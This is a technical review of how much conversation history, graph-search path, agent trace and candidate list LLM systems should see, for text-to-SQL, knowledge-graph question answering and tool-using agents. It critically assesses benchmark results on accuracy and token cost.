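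For 96 of those cases, the researchers replaced the assistant's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the carryover disappeared every time. That was almost guaranteed, since a reply can't repeat an error from an answer that is no longer in the prompt, so the result is weaker than it looks. It does fit with Li and colleagues' finding that length alone isn't the cause. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologized for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, so it had evidently treated the filler as its own output.

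The comparison between real and simulated conversations has some weaknesses. Huang and colleagues' main test used replies that other models had written in the original chats. When each tested model instead built up its own history, leaving out the replies often made little difference to quality. Their scores also depend on a judge's preference, whereas an SQL query can be checked by whether it returns the right result. A summary that reads well might still omit a year that the next query needs.

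Huang and colleagues also trained a small classifier to decide, for each message, whether the model should see its earlier replies. With GPT-5.2, this kept more than 99% of the performance achieved with the full history and used 87% of the tokens. This modest saving suggests that deciding when to omit the replies is harder than showing that they are often unnecessary.

### When the user takes something back

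A model given all the user's messages may still combine them incorrectly, because a later message can cancel part of an earlier one. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift*, built the TIDE-Bench benchmark around this problem. They wrote three dialogues for each of 514 queries from BIRD. In two of them, the user withdraws or replaces part of the request after the model has written its first query.

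All twelve models registered the change in at least 94.9% of these dialogues, but only about 45–55% of the new queries in the simpler kind of dialogue were correct. This gap may overstate how badly the models handle changes. The benchmark counts a change as registered whenever something from the first query is missing in the second, even if the model removed the wrong condition. To write a correct second query, the model must also interpret the rest of the request correctly, and BIRD questions are hard even without a change of mind. Some of the reference queries may also be wrong, given how many errors Jin and Zhu found in BIRD.

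Ten of the twelve models had the most difficulty when the user dropped a filter, such as a range of years, even though this makes the new query simpler than the old one. GPT-5.4 got 42.3% of these queries right, compared with 61.7% when the user changed what the result should show. Liu, Lin and their colleagues suggest that models have trouble working out which earlier condition the user means.

Earlier mistakes also persist when the model handles a later change correctly. In one dialogue, the user asked which coaches had disappointing seasons between 2000 and 2010. The reference query uses the team's record over the whole season, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B both used the coach's own record, and neither asked which one the user meant. When the user then asked for all years, both models removed the year restriction but still used the coach's own record.

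Models were 6 to 12 points less accurate on the final query when the dialogue began with an ambiguous question like this, although the correct final query was the same. Inherited errors explain part of that drop. In other cases, the model may have lacked information it needed because it hadn't asked for it. Each of these questions requires two clarifications, and every model asked for both in fewer than 5% of the dialogues.

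### Carrying the last query or a compact state

Several text-to-SQL methods replace most of the assistant's side of the history with something shorter. For the question about orders over 80 euros, the prompt could include the query that answered the previous question:

```
Previous query: SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;
Question: How many of those were over 80 euros?
```

The model then only has to add a condition on the amount. The program could also store the table and the year as a compact state, much like the block of extracted values in EnterpriseMem-Bench. Either approach gives the constraints exactly and takes much less text than a conversation.

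Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Track-SQL*, keep all the user's questions and add one earlier query. The program chooses this query by adding two scores, one for how similar the questions are in meaning and one for how much their tables and columns overlap. The second score matters because "Who are the female students?" and "Of those, who has a pet?" are related but not similar. A separate component selects the relevant columns from the schema.

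On SParC and CoSQL, two collections of conversations about databases, the method made a 7-billion-parameter model trained for the task more accurate. With the selected query, the model answered 75.4% of SParC questions correctly, compared with 72.7% without it. The share of conversations in which every answer was right rose from 51.9% to 57.8%. On CoSQL, the gains were 1.8 percentage points for single questions and 5.8 for whole conversations.

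Chen and colleagues also found that a wrong earlier query can cause further errors, and that including an earlier query tended to spread errors on the most difficult questions. Their syntax check on earlier queries can't catch a query that runs but returns the wrong result, or one that is right only by chance. For example, "year >= 2023" correctly selects 2023 orders only while the orders table has none from 2024. Several later queries may copy that condition before 2024 orders are added and the results become wrong.

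Chen and colleagues tried rewriting follow-ups as complete questions, such as "How many of the 2023 orders were over 80 euros?", which need no history. They report severe error propagation, so they keep the user's original words.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rose-SQL*, avoid training and instead select the earlier turn that best explains the current question. They measure this with perplexity, a number that is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. If Q is the current question, number i in the conversation, and Q_h is an earlier one, the score for turn h is

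```
score(h) = (PPL(Q) − PPL(Q | Q_h)) / PPL(Q) × h / i
```

Suppose the fourth question has a perplexity of 40 alone, 10 after the third question and 20 after the first. The third turn scores 0.75 × 3/4, or 0.56, and the first scores 0.5 × 1/4, or 0.13, so the program chooses the third. The second factor in each product favors recent turns, which is reasonable for most follow-ups but would count against a constraint the user gave at the start.

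The model also writes a plan before the query. The program can encode this plan as ten yes-or-no entries that record whether the query needs a join, a filter, a sorting step and so on. It uses these entries to find conversations in the training data that developed in a similar way, and shows them to the model as worked examples.

The plan and the examples helped more than adding the selected earlier turn. With Qwen3-8B on SParC, the plan raised accuracy from 67.0% to 72.6%, while adding the selected turn as the final step raised it from 76.2% to 78.7%. On CoSQL, that final step raised accuracy from 73.3% to 74.5%, but lowered it from 69.9% to 68.6% on a stricter test that runs each query on several databases.

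Accuracy did not keep rising with more examples. On SParC, the share of fully correct conversations was 50.0% with one example, 62.6% with two and 53.3% with three. On CoSQL, one example was best. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to noise and ambiguity from the extra examples. However, the peak at two is suspiciously sharp, and their main results use the number of examples that scored best on the same questions for each dataset, so the advantage may be smaller on new conversations.

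### User constraints and assistant text

The user's messages can set requirements, while the assistant's replies can contain guesses. If the user says "only 2023", a correct answer must be limited to that year until the user changes it. If the assistant writes that it will count only paid orders, it is guessing and may be wrong. When a prompt includes both as plain history, the model can tell the requirement from the guess only by who wrote each message.

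The evidence favors keeping the user's messages in full and being more selective about the model's replies. User messages are usually shorter, and leaving out the replies did little harm on average in the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues. But the losses on Python code and with DeepSeek V3.2 are too large to justify deleting every reply by default.

Choosing which turns to keep by author alone is also too crude, because an assistant's reply can contain part of what the user wants. If the assistant asks "Do you mean paid orders?" and the user says "Yes", the constraint is in the assistant's question, and the "Yes" is meaningless without it. In a conversation about a knowledge graph, a user might ask where Marie Curie was born and then which river flows through "it". The graph controller needs the entity Warsaw, which came from the first answer. It could search for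 the birthplace again, but storing Warsaw with the question that led to it takes less computation and makes a mistake easier to trace.

The previous SQL query is a borderline case because the assistant wrote it, but it may state the user's constraints more exactly than anything else in the prompt. A sensible design would include it as a draft alongside the user's own messages, so that the model can notice when the two disagree. A compact state needs the same treatment, and the program must also delete a value when the user withdraws it. Telling the model that stored values are authoritative, as EnterpriseMem-Bench does, is safe only if they are correct and up to date.

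## Path history: how much of the route should the model see

A path history is a more reliable record than a dialogue history. The graph controller stores each hop as it happened, so the path contains no guesses about what a user meant, and no user can withdraw part of it later. Even if the model chose a useless relation, the triple it followed is still in the graph. The reasons to hide part of the path are therefore that old hops may distract the model from the current choice and that the model has to process them again at every step.

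### Why graph systems show the path

In Sun and colleagues' Think-on-Graph, the model reads the explored paths to judge whether it can answer yet, and people can read them to find out where an answer came from. One test question asks for the spring training stadium of the team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic. The system went from the mascot to the Philadelphia Phillies, and from the team to Bright House Field. The correct answer by then was Spectrum Field, and a reader can see from the path which triple in the graph was out of date.

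Neither use requires the path when the model chooses a relation, and Think-on-Graph's prompt for that step leaves it out. A variant called ToG-R also leaves out the intermediate entities when the model judges whether it can answer, showing it only the starting entity, the chain of relations and the entities at the end. Sun and colleagues argue that intermediate names can mislead a model if they are unfamiliar or missing from the graph. With GPT-4, ToG-R scored 69.5% on CWQ and 81.9% on WebQSP, compared with 67.6% and 82.6% for the standard version. ToG-R also picks among entities at random instead of asking the model, so these scores don't isolate the effect of hiding names, but the changes together did little harm.

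Shan and Luo say that systems commonly show the model the complete path at every relation choice, and that nobody had tested this default. Their description fits systems that keep a running context, such as Search-on-Graph, better than it fits Think-on-Graph.

### Bounded Path Context

Shan and Luo's controller, Bounded Path Context, has a setting K for the number of recent hops that the relation-selection prompt shows. After t hops, the controller has stored the path

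```
p_t = (e_0, r_1, e_1, ..., r_t, e_t)
```

where e_0 is the topic entity, each r is a relation and e_t is the current entity. The visible history is

```
h_K(p_t) = nothing               if K = 0
           the last K hops       if 0 < K < t
           the whole path p_t    if K ≥ t, or K = full
```

The search then works as follows:

1. The controller starts one path at each topic entity.
2. For every open path, it writes a prompt with the question, the visible history, the current entity and up to fifty of that entity's relations in sorted order.
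3. The model returns up to three relations or the word STOP. The controller closes the path if the model stops, if it can't match the reply to a listed relation, or if the entity has no outgoing relations.
4. For each chosen relation, the controller adds up to three of the entities it leads to, so one path can become nine.
5. The controller keeps at most sixteen paths, giving priority to open ones, and repeats the process up to a depth of five hops.
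6. The model receives the question and the first eight remaining paths, each in full, and names the answers.

The last step is the same for every K, so the model always sees whole paths when it answers. The graphs, the limits on the search, the format of the final prompt and the temperature of zero also stay fixed. K can still affect the final prompt indirectly, because different relation choices lead to different final paths.

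Shan and Luo tested K = 0, 1, 2 and full on all 1,628 WebQSP and 3,531 CWQ test questions, with compressed versions of two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-4B. The average WebQSP question has about ten correct answers, but the controller follows a relation to only three entities. It therefore can't retrieve a long list of answers through a single relation, which limits F1 under every setting.

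### One question under three settings

An invented example is the question "Where was the mother of the mayor of Anna Berg's home town born?" The home town is Elmstad, its mayor is Clara Holm, and Clara's mother is Ruth Holm. The model sees the following history when the search reaches Clara and when it reaches Ruth.

| Setting | At Clara Holm | At Ruth Holm |
|---|---|---|
| K = 0 | none | none |
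| K = 1 | Elmstad -> mayor -> Clara Holm | Clara Holm -> mother -> Ruth Holm |
| Full | Anna Berg -> home town -> Elmstad -> mayor -> Clara Holm | Anna Berg -> home town -> Elmstad -> mayor -> Clara Holm -> mother -> Ruth Holm |

Suppose Clara Holm's relations include "mother", "place of birth" and "spouse". The right choice is "mother", but with K = 0 the prompt doesn't show whether Clara Holm is the mayor or the mayor's mother. If she were the mother, "place of birth" would be right. Including the last hop in the prompt resolves the ambiguity. The model could also choose both relations, since it may return three, which would add an extra branch without losing the answer.

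At Ruth Holm, the right choice is "place of birth", and the last hop is again enough to make it. The full history also mentions Elmstad. Because the question asks for a place, a model might mistake Elmstad for the answer and reply STOP one hop too early. With K = 1, the prompt no longer includes Elmstad.

Shan and Luo found similar patterns when they read the questions on which their settings disagreed. On questions where K = 0 did better, the full history had often introduced a plausible entity from earlier in the search. On questions where full history did better, the model often needed a previous hop to interpret the current entity. They give no counts for either pattern.

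### What the experiment found

The table gives answer-set F1 for each setting.

| Model and dataset | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 2 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, WebQSP | 0.485 | 0.487 | 0.470 | 0.472 |
| 9B, CWQ | 0.287 | 0.283 | 0.277 | 0.274 |
| 4B, WebQSP | 0.473 | 0.490 | 0.481 | 0.486 |
| 4B, CWQ | 0.265 | 0.297 | 0.286 | 0.287 |

Full history is never the best setting, and K = 1 is the best in three of the four rows. Hiding the path completely (K = 0) worked well for the 9B model, but it gave the 4B model its worst results on both datasets. This may be because the larger model can more often use the question and its own knowledge to work out how an entity fits in.

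The differences are small, and most questions show none. With the 9B model, K = 0 and full history gave the same F1 on 71% of WebQSP questions and 84% of CWQ questions. K = 1 and full history gave the same F1 on 78% and 88%. Many of these ties must be questions that the model failed under both settings, because even the best 9B settings put a wrong answer first on about two-thirds of CWQ questions.

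The effect of hiding the path (K = 0) also depended on the number of correct answers. For the 9B model, it raised mean F1 on single-answer questions by 0.027 in WebQSP and 0.020 in CWQ. On questions with several answers, it lowered mean F1 by 0.002 in WebQSP and 0.010 in CWQ.

Two controls confirm that the model needs the graph and has to choose its relations well. When the controller picked relations at random, the 9B model's F1 was 0.186 on WebQSP and 0.147 on CWQ. With only the question and no graph, it scored 0.260 and 0.188. Random paths apparently led to lower scores than no paths, although the two controls also used different prompts.

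The system is weak by current standards. Its best Hits@1 on WebQSP is 64.8%, compared with the 91.7% reported for Search-on-Graph-R1. The 4B model with K = 1 also had a higher F1 than the 9B model under any setting, which suggests that something other than the model's ability, such as the search limits, holds the scores down. A better search might change how much the path matters.

### Why the savings are modest

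Under full history, path text grows with the square of the depth. A path that survives to depth D adds D(D − 1)/2 earlier hops to its prompts, compared with D − 1 when K = 1. At the experiment's depth of five, K = 1 therefore removes 6 of the 10 hops. Yet on CWQ, the 9B model's total input fell by only 8.7% with K = 1 and 12.1% with K = 0.

| Setting (9B, CWQ) | Calls | Total input tokens | Tokens per call |
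|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0 | 147,100 | 36.69 million | 249 |
| K = 1 | 139,100 | 38.09 million | 274 |
| K = 2 | 139,100 | 39.98 million | 287 |
| Full | 139,100 | 41.74 million | 300 |

Dividing total tokens by calls shows that the full path accounts for about 50 of the 300 tokens in an average prompt. Most of the rest is the instructions, the question and the list of relations, which changing K doesn't shorten. Removing the path therefore saves at most about 17% of tokens per call. The K = 0 runs also made about 6% more calls, which offset part of that saving.

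On WebQSP, K = 0 needed 13% more calls than full history, so its total input fell by only 6.4%, compared with 9.7% for K = 1. Showing one hop therefore used less input than showing none. Both K = 0 figures are less certain here because Shan and Luo reconstructed them from an interrupted run.

Stopping sooner could save many more tokens. Shan and Luo also built a version of Think-on-Graph in which the model checks after each hop whether it can answer. With the 9B model on WebQSP, this version used 5.84 million input tokens, less than half as many as any setting of K, and scored 0.465. With the 4B model it scored 0.498, higher than any setting of K. But with the 4B model on CWQ, it scored only 0.238 and used more tokens than any setting of K.

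### How firm the result is

Shan and Luo compared the 9B settings question by question. K = 1 beat full history on WebQSP by 0.015 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.028), and K = 0 beat full history on CWQ by 0.013 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.024). Both intervals exclude zero, but sign tests, which count only how many questions improved and how many got worse, were not significant. On WebQSP, 192 questions improved and 162 got worse (p = 0.12), and on CWQ, 297 improved and 262 got worse (p = 0.15).

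These two comparisons also use whichever of three bounded settings scored best on each dataset's test questions, which tends to exaggerate a gain. In four smaller tests through an online API, each with 200 questions, K = 0 beat full history twice, lost once and practically tied once. The paired tests cover only the 9B model. With the 4B model, K = 1 beats full history on WebQSP by just 0.004.

Two of the full-history runs on CWQ have problems. In the run with the 9B model, some prompts exceeded the 2,048-token limit used for the other settings, so Shan and Luo raised the limit to 4,096. They can't rule out that this change affected accuracy as well as speed.

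The 4B run on CWQ is harder to explain. A longer history should add tokens, but this run used 17.3 million input tokens with full history, compared with 29 to 33 million for the bounded settings. The total was low because the run made only 56,800 calls, compared with 111,900 for K = 1. Its prompts were of normal length, about 305 tokens per call. History length can't directly account for the smaller number of calls, and the 4B run on WebQSP made about as many calls with full history as with K = 1. The CWQ searches may have stopped much earlier, in which case the settings differed in more than their prompts, or the log may cover only part of a run that restarted. Until the cause is known, the 4B comparison on CWQ deserves little weight.

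It is also unclear which decisions produced the gains. At the first choice of relation there are no earlier hops, so every setting gives the model the same information. At the second choice, K = 1 and full history both show the single earlier hop. Most WebQSP questions need only one hop, so the visible history can't affect the choice that reaches the answer.

Path history can affect what the search does next. With the 9B model, 81% of WebQSP searches ran the full five hops with full history, compared with 93% with no history (K = 0). The extra hops add irrelevant entities to the paths that the model reads at the end. The WebQSP result may therefore depend less on how well the model picks a relation than on where the search goes after passing the answer.

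The rule for keeping paths may put full history at a disadvantage. When more than sixteen paths remain, the controller drops closed paths first, so it can discard a path on which the model correctly stopped. Searches with full history ended early more often, which suggests that they were more likely to lose correct paths this way. A fairer test would protect closed paths or score each relation choice separately.

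### Systems that keep a record for backtracking

*Plan-on-Graph* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger case for keeping a record of the search. The system first splits the question into smaller goals. After each round of exploration, it updates a memory of everything retrieved so far, the paths followed, and what the model knows about each goal. If the model can't answer yet, it uses this memory to decide whether to go back to an entity it had passed over.

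In one of their examples, the question is which Taylor Swift song won an American Music Award. The model first explores three songs and finds none with that award. The memory records this, and the model returns to the songs it had skipped, including "Blank Space", the answer. A controller that could only extend its current paths would never reach that song.

Chen and colleagues removed parts of Plan-on-Graph one at a time, using GPT-3.5.

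| Version | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 63.2% | 82.0% | 76.5% |
| Without memory | 58.9% | 77.5% | 69.3% |
| Without backtracking | 59.4% | 78.1% | 70.5% |

GrailQA is another set of questions about Freebase. Removing the memory lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 7.2 points, much more than any change in K did in Shan and Luo's experiment. But removing only the backtracking lowered it almost as much, by 3.8 to 6.0 points. Most of the memory's value therefore seems to come from helping the model decide when and where to go back. The ablation removes all three parts of the memory at once, so it can't show how much the paths contribute.

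These results are consistent with Shan and Luo's. Plan-on-Graph's relation-selection prompt contains the question, the smaller goals, the current entity and its relations, but no path. The memory goes into the prompts for judging progress, backtracking and answering. Bounded Path Context has no backtracking, so Shan and Luo's experiment couldn't have revealed this benefit.

Plan-on-Graph no longer has the best scores. The system in *CoG* (2026), which also includes a step for recovering from failed searches, beats it by 27.1 F1 points on CWQ with GPT-4. *Exemplar-Guided Planing* (2025) keeps Plan-on-Graph's memory almost unchanged, because earlier paths help the model understand how entities relate and correct mistakes in its route.

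A memory can also require more computation than its benefits justify. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) compares Plan-on-Graph with ToG-2, a graph system that has neither memory nor backtracking, on conversations in which the user reveals a request piece by piece. Plan-on-Graph made 47.5 model calls per conversation for retrieval alone, compared with 6.9 for ToG-2. Across eight models and five datasets, the results gave no practical reason to prefer Plan-on-Graph's more elaborate search for such conversations. The two systems differ in many other ways, though, and both searched graphs extracted from text instead of a curated graph like Freebase.

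### Remembering what failed

The path to the current entity contains only the hops that led there, not the branches that the search tried and abandoned. A model may need a record of both, but Shan and Luo varied only the visible path.

*MemPlan* (2026) tests a memory of failures in text-based games, where an agent has to plan without seeing everything around it. Without that memory, the agent could still make plans, but it kept returning to guesses that had already proved wrong. The test covered only seven game tasks, with three runs of each.

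The value of such a record can change during a task. *When to Forget* (2026) describes a course-selection task in which an agent had a record of six failed attempts to find a suitable slot. At step 15, the agent succeeded with the full record and failed with a summary of it. At step 27, it recovered in two steps with either version, but needed twelve with no record. The summary used 1,908 fewer tokens than the full record at that point. A fixed rule such as "keep the last five steps" would treat both moments alike. This single example doesn't show how often the value changes.

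### Trimming the traces of other agents

Software agents face a similar problem on a larger scale. An agent that fixes bugs reads files, runs tests and adds each result to its context, so the prompt records everything it has done. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found in *The Complexity Trap* that tool output makes up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. They replaced tool output from before the last ten turns with a short placeholder and kept all of the agent's reasoning and commands.

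On 500 real programming problems, this reduced costs by at least half in four of five model configurations. Solve rates changed by less than three percentage points in four configurations, but the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on fell significantly, from 40.4% to 36.4%. The savings are much larger than Shan and Luo's because old tool output fills most of a coding agent's prompt, whereas the path is a small part of a relation-selection prompt.

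The best number of turns to keep differed between agents. With the same ten-turn window, the OpenHands agent did much worse, and it needed 58 turns to do well. OpenHands keeps failed attempts at a command in its trace, while the first agent removes some of them, so ten of its turns may contain less useful information. A value of K chosen for one graph controller may be just as hard to transfer to another.

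Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, tested how the timing and content of deletions affect two coding agents. They ran 100 programming problems under 42 deletion rules. Half the rules left the last two turns intact, and the agents solved significantly fewer problems in only 5 of 42 comparisons. The other half deleted material before the agent's next step, and the agents solved significantly fewer in 19 of 42. With only 100 problems, the tests could easily miss a loss of several points, but the effect of timing is clear. It also fits the finding that showing one hop is safer than showing none.

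Deleting the agent's older reasoning did little harm, but deleting tool output often made the agent fetch the same material again, at up to 7.5 times the rate without deletion. Some of the deletion rules picked outputs at random, which let Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues compare deleted and retained outputs fairly. The agents fetched deleted outputs again 1.5 to 5 times as often as retained ones, so some of the deleted material was evidently still useful. An agent can therefore repeat a lot of work even when its success rate is unchanged.

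Shorter prompts also didn't reliably cost less. Many providers charge less for the opening text of a prompt if it matches the start of the previous prompt, because they can reuse earlier computation. Deleting old text breaks this match, so the provider charges full price for everything after the deletion. In the 42 comparisons that left the last two turns intact, costs would have fallen in 26 if every input token cost the same, but in none with the discount. The same problem could affect a graph system like Search-on-Graph, which adds each step to a running context. It matters less for Bounded Path Context, which writes a new prompt for every relation choice.

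The clearest case of a full history hurting performance comes from office work. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani et al., 2026), GPT-5 entered hotel bills into accounting software. It completed 71.0% of the tasks with its full history, 79.0% with only its last five tool calls, and 91.6% with those five calls and a short summary of what came just before them.

The errors explain much of the pattern. With full history, the agent relied on an outdated view of the form in 34 of 250 runs, compared with 6 when it saw only five calls. But with only five calls, it stopped too early in 18 runs, compared with 9 with full history, probably because it had lost track of what was left to enter. Adding the summary reduced early stops to 3, which is surprising because the summary covers only the three most recently removed messages.

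An old view of a form is outdated as soon as the agent enters another amount, but the triples in a graph path don't change during the search, so old hops can distract a model without misinforming it about the current state. This may be why trimming gained eight points in the accounting software and at most about two in Shan and Luo's graph searches.

### A different history for each decision

One visible hop is a reasonable starting point for choosing the next relation. It was the best or second-best setting for both models on both datasets, and it covers cases like Clara Holm's, where the entity's name alone is ambiguous. But if a question sets two conditions and the search met one of them three hops ago, the last hop doesn't show that. A short list of the conditions already met, like Plan-on-Graph's record of its goals, may help more than the full path.

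The decisions to stop, go back or give an answer depend on the whole search, so there is a stronger reason to include the complete path and a record of failed branches in those prompts. If a search checks its progress once per round, it makes far fewer of these calls than calls to choose a relation, so the extra text also adds fewer tokens overall.

Ordinary code can handle some of this without adding text to the prompt. Bounded Path Context has no rule against returning to an entity already on the path, so with K = 0 a model could walk from Warsaw to the Vistula and back to Warsaw. The controller could block the return step.

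Neither Shan and Luo nor Chen and colleagues varied the history separately in the prompts for choosing relations, stopping, backtracking and answering. An experiment that did so within one system would show which of these prompts work better with the path included. It should also record whether each relation choice was right, because a higher final F1 score could come either from better choices or from leftover paths that happened to be better.

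## Candidate lists: length, order and missing answers

At each step of a graph search, the model chooses from a list of relations prepared by the controller. Shortening this list may make the choice easier but may remove the right relation. The order of the list can also affect the choice. The same problems arise when a model picks an entity from search results, and when a program decides which database columns to describe in a text-to-SQL prompt.

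### Longer lists

Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models questions with one right option and between 4 and 159 wrong ones. One task was to find the passage that fits a question, and another was to find the diagnosis that fits a patient's record.

| Model and task | 5 options | 160 options |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, passages | 88.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, passages | 95.3% | 62.2% |
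| Qwen3-30B, passages | 99.3% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4, diagnoses | 98.5% | 77.5% |

With 640 diagnoses to choose from, GPT-5.4's score fell to 49.0% and Qwen3-30B's to about 9%. In tests on two small models, step-by-step reasoning, self-criticism, worked examples and comparing options in pairs did not stop the decline, although some raised the scores.

Any system that sometimes chooses wrongly will tend to become less accurate as the list grows, because each extra option is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a model prefers the right answer to any single wrong one 99.62% of the time, and its errors are independent. It would be right 98.5% of the time with five options, which matches GPT-5.4's accuracy, but only about 55% of the time with 160. GPT-5.4 did much better than 55% with 160 options, probably because its errors cluster on hard questions. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't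 prove that models have a special weakness with long lists.

Lin and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' probabilities. They scored each option by the log-probability that the model would answer with that option's number, then subtracted the best wrong option's score from the right answer's. A negative gap means a wrong option scored higher than the right one. As the list grew from 5 to 160 options, the average gap, adjusted for the length of the answer text, fell from 1.97 to 0.80 for Qwen3-30B, from 0.57 to −0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.75 to −0.45 for Phi-4-mini.

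Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to falling confidence in the right answer, whose score dropped sharply while the best wrong option's score stayed fairly stable. That explanation is less certain than the shrinking gap, because the probabilities of all the options can't add up to more than one. A longer list therefore lowers the right answer's probability even if the model's preferences haven't changed. If a model favors the right answer 20 to 1 over every rival, its probability is 20/24, or 83%, with four rivals and 20/179, or 11%, with 159, but the gap is the same. A shrinking gap shows that the model has more trouble separating the right answer from its strongest rival, though a longer list is also more likely to contain a strong rival.

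A longer list also makes the prompt longer, so as a control, the researchers added up to 7,520 tokens of neutral text without adding any options. Accuracy on the passage task stayed the same or rose slightly. On the diagnosis task, the three models tested lost between 3.0 and 8.5 points at the full length, a far smaller loss than longer lists caused.

The control is incomplete because going from 5 to 160 options adds about 14,000 tokens of passages or 18,000 of diagnoses, roughly twice as much as the neutral text. Classifying scientific papers gives better evidence because the options are short. Accuracy still fell as the list grew, even though a prompt with 160 options was only about 1,400 tokens long. This task is probably the closest match to a graph search, since relation names are also short.

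### Smaller groups and shuffled lists

Lin and colleagues tested two remedies that change only how the program presents the options. Staged selection works like a knockout tournament:

1. The program splits the list into small groups.
2. The model picks one option from each group, in a separate prompt.
3. The program puts the winners in a new list and repeats the process until one option is left.

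With groups of five, 160 options become 32, then 7, then 2, then 1. This takes 32 + 7 + 2 + 1 = 42 calls, many of which can run at the same time.

The other remedy uses shuffled repeats:

1. The program shuffles the whole list several times, and the model picks one option from each version.
2. If the model picks the same option every time, that option is the answer.
3. If the picks differ, the program puts them in a short list and the model makes a final choice.

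The main comparison used Llama-3.1-8B with 160 passages.

| Method | Accuracy | Average calls | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list, one call | 57.5% | 1 | 2.5 seconds |
| Staged selection | 71.0% | 42 | 6.0 seconds |
| Shuffled repeats | 76.5% | 5.8 | 8.7 seconds |

Lin and colleagues put the gain from both methods at roughly 20 points, for passages and diagnoses alike, but in this table shuffling gains 19.0 points and staged selection only 13.5. More seriously, the results for shuffling conflict. To check that the gain didn't depend on lucky shuffles, the researchers ran the shuffled method with five random seeds, using the same model, task and list length. The average was 54.4%, lower than the score for a single unshuffled list. The two results can't both describe the same procedure, so the benefit of shuffling is uncertain until someone explains the difference.

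In staged selection, the right answer has to win every round, because an option that loses once can't return. If it had a 95% chance of winning each round, it would survive four rounds only 81% of the time. Groups of 10 or 20 worked better than smaller ones, which makes sense because they need fewer rounds. With groups of 20, selecting from 160 options takes only nine calls.

When the model chooses repeatedly from a reshuffled list, the right answer needs to be chosen only once to reach the final list. Each extra shuffle gives the right answer another chance, but can also add another wrong answer to the final list. The model can still choose wrongly from that list, and adding more shuffles eventually stopped helping.

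These remedies add many model calls to a graph search, because the search repeats the choice so often. Shan and Luo's controller already makes about 39 calls per CWQ question when it shows the full path. Replacing each call with 5.8 would bring the total to about 225. Shuffling would be more sensible if used only for unusually long lists, or for a first choice that determines the rest of the search.

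### The order of the options

On long lists, models tend to choose options near the front. With 160 diagnoses, Llama-3.1-8B took 81% of its answers from the first fifth of the list, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%. Lin and colleagues spread the right answers evenly, so an unbiased model would take about 20% of its answers from that fifth. The pattern remained when they numbered the options backwards, which rules out a simple preference for low numbers as the explanation.

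In another test, the researchers first identified the wrong option that a model scored highest, then inserted the right answer at different positions. The later the right answer came, the more often the model still chose the wrong option. Putting the most plausible candidates last may therefore make the task harder.

*LELA* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) tested the effect of candidate order on shorter lists. Its system does entity linking, which matches a name in a text to an entry in a knowledge base, for example by deciding whether "Paris" refers to the French capital or to Zola's novel. A search supplies possible entries, a separate ranking model scores them, and a language model chooses from the top ten. The table shows how often the language model chose correctly on names from fan-written wikis when the right entry was among the retrieved candidates.

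| Model | Ranked by relevance | Right answer first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 81.9% | 81.9% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 74.4% | 75.4% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.8% | 65.2% | 61.0% |

The order made almost no difference to Magistral-Small, but it changed the smallest model's score by almost five points. Both Qwen models did slightly worse with a random order than with the right answer last (73.7% and 61.6%). If only the right answer's position mattered, scores with a random order should have fallen between those with the right answer first and last. The order of the wrong candidates seems to matter too. A ranked list may give the model a useful hint, even though the prompt doesn't mention that it is ranked.

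Results with very short lists also suggest that large models are less sensitive to order, but the relationship is uneven. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, took four-option exam questions from MMLU and put the right answer at A for every question, then at B, then C, then D. When the models answered directly, the spread between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 6.6 for Qwen3-8B, but 12.1 for the far larger Qwen3-235B. It was 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. The smallest model had the largest spread, but size alone doesn't predict the other results well.

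In English, asking the models to think step by step reduced the spread for six of the eight tested, and all eight then had a spread of about 5 points or less. The spread was much larger in some other languages, even with this instruction. GPT-5.2 had a spread of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B had 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. Worked examples could also add bias. Five of them increased DeepSeek-V3.2's spread from 1.6 to 10.1 points when it answered directly.

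Li and colleagues also varied the position of one relevant document among twenty. Models usually did best when it was at the beginning or the end, whereas in the exam questions the first position had the advantage. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was mostly 2 to 4 points, and with only 500 questions per language, chance could explain much of that. DeepSeek models that wrote long reasoning before answering gave more even results on both tasks. Li and colleagues call such models nearly immune to position bias, but tests with four options and twenty documents are weak evidence of how they would handle 160 options.

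When the program has to shorten a list anyway, ranking by relevance is a reasonable default. It puts the likely answers in the positions that weaker models attend to most, and in the LELA tests it was the best of the orders that can be produced without knowing the answer. But a confident ranking that is wrong could draw the model toward the wrong option. Anyone comparing two prompts should also vary the order or hold it fixed, so that a lucky position isn't mistaken for a better prompt.

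### When the right answer isn't on the list

A model that must choose from a list can't be right if the filter has removed the answer. Its overall accuracy is therefore

```
accuracy = recall × accuracy when the answer is on the list
```

where recall is the share of lists that still contain the right answer. Suppose a model gets 70% right with the full list and 80% right with a short list that contains the answer. The filter has to keep the answer in 0.70 / 0.80, or 87.5%, of cases to break even. With a recall of 95%, the short list gives 76% accuracy, but with a recall of 80% it gives only 64%.

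This calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes fall on questions of average difficulty. If the filter mostly drops answers that the model would have missed anyway, a lower recall is enough. A designer can check this by giving the model the full list for the questions where the filter failed.

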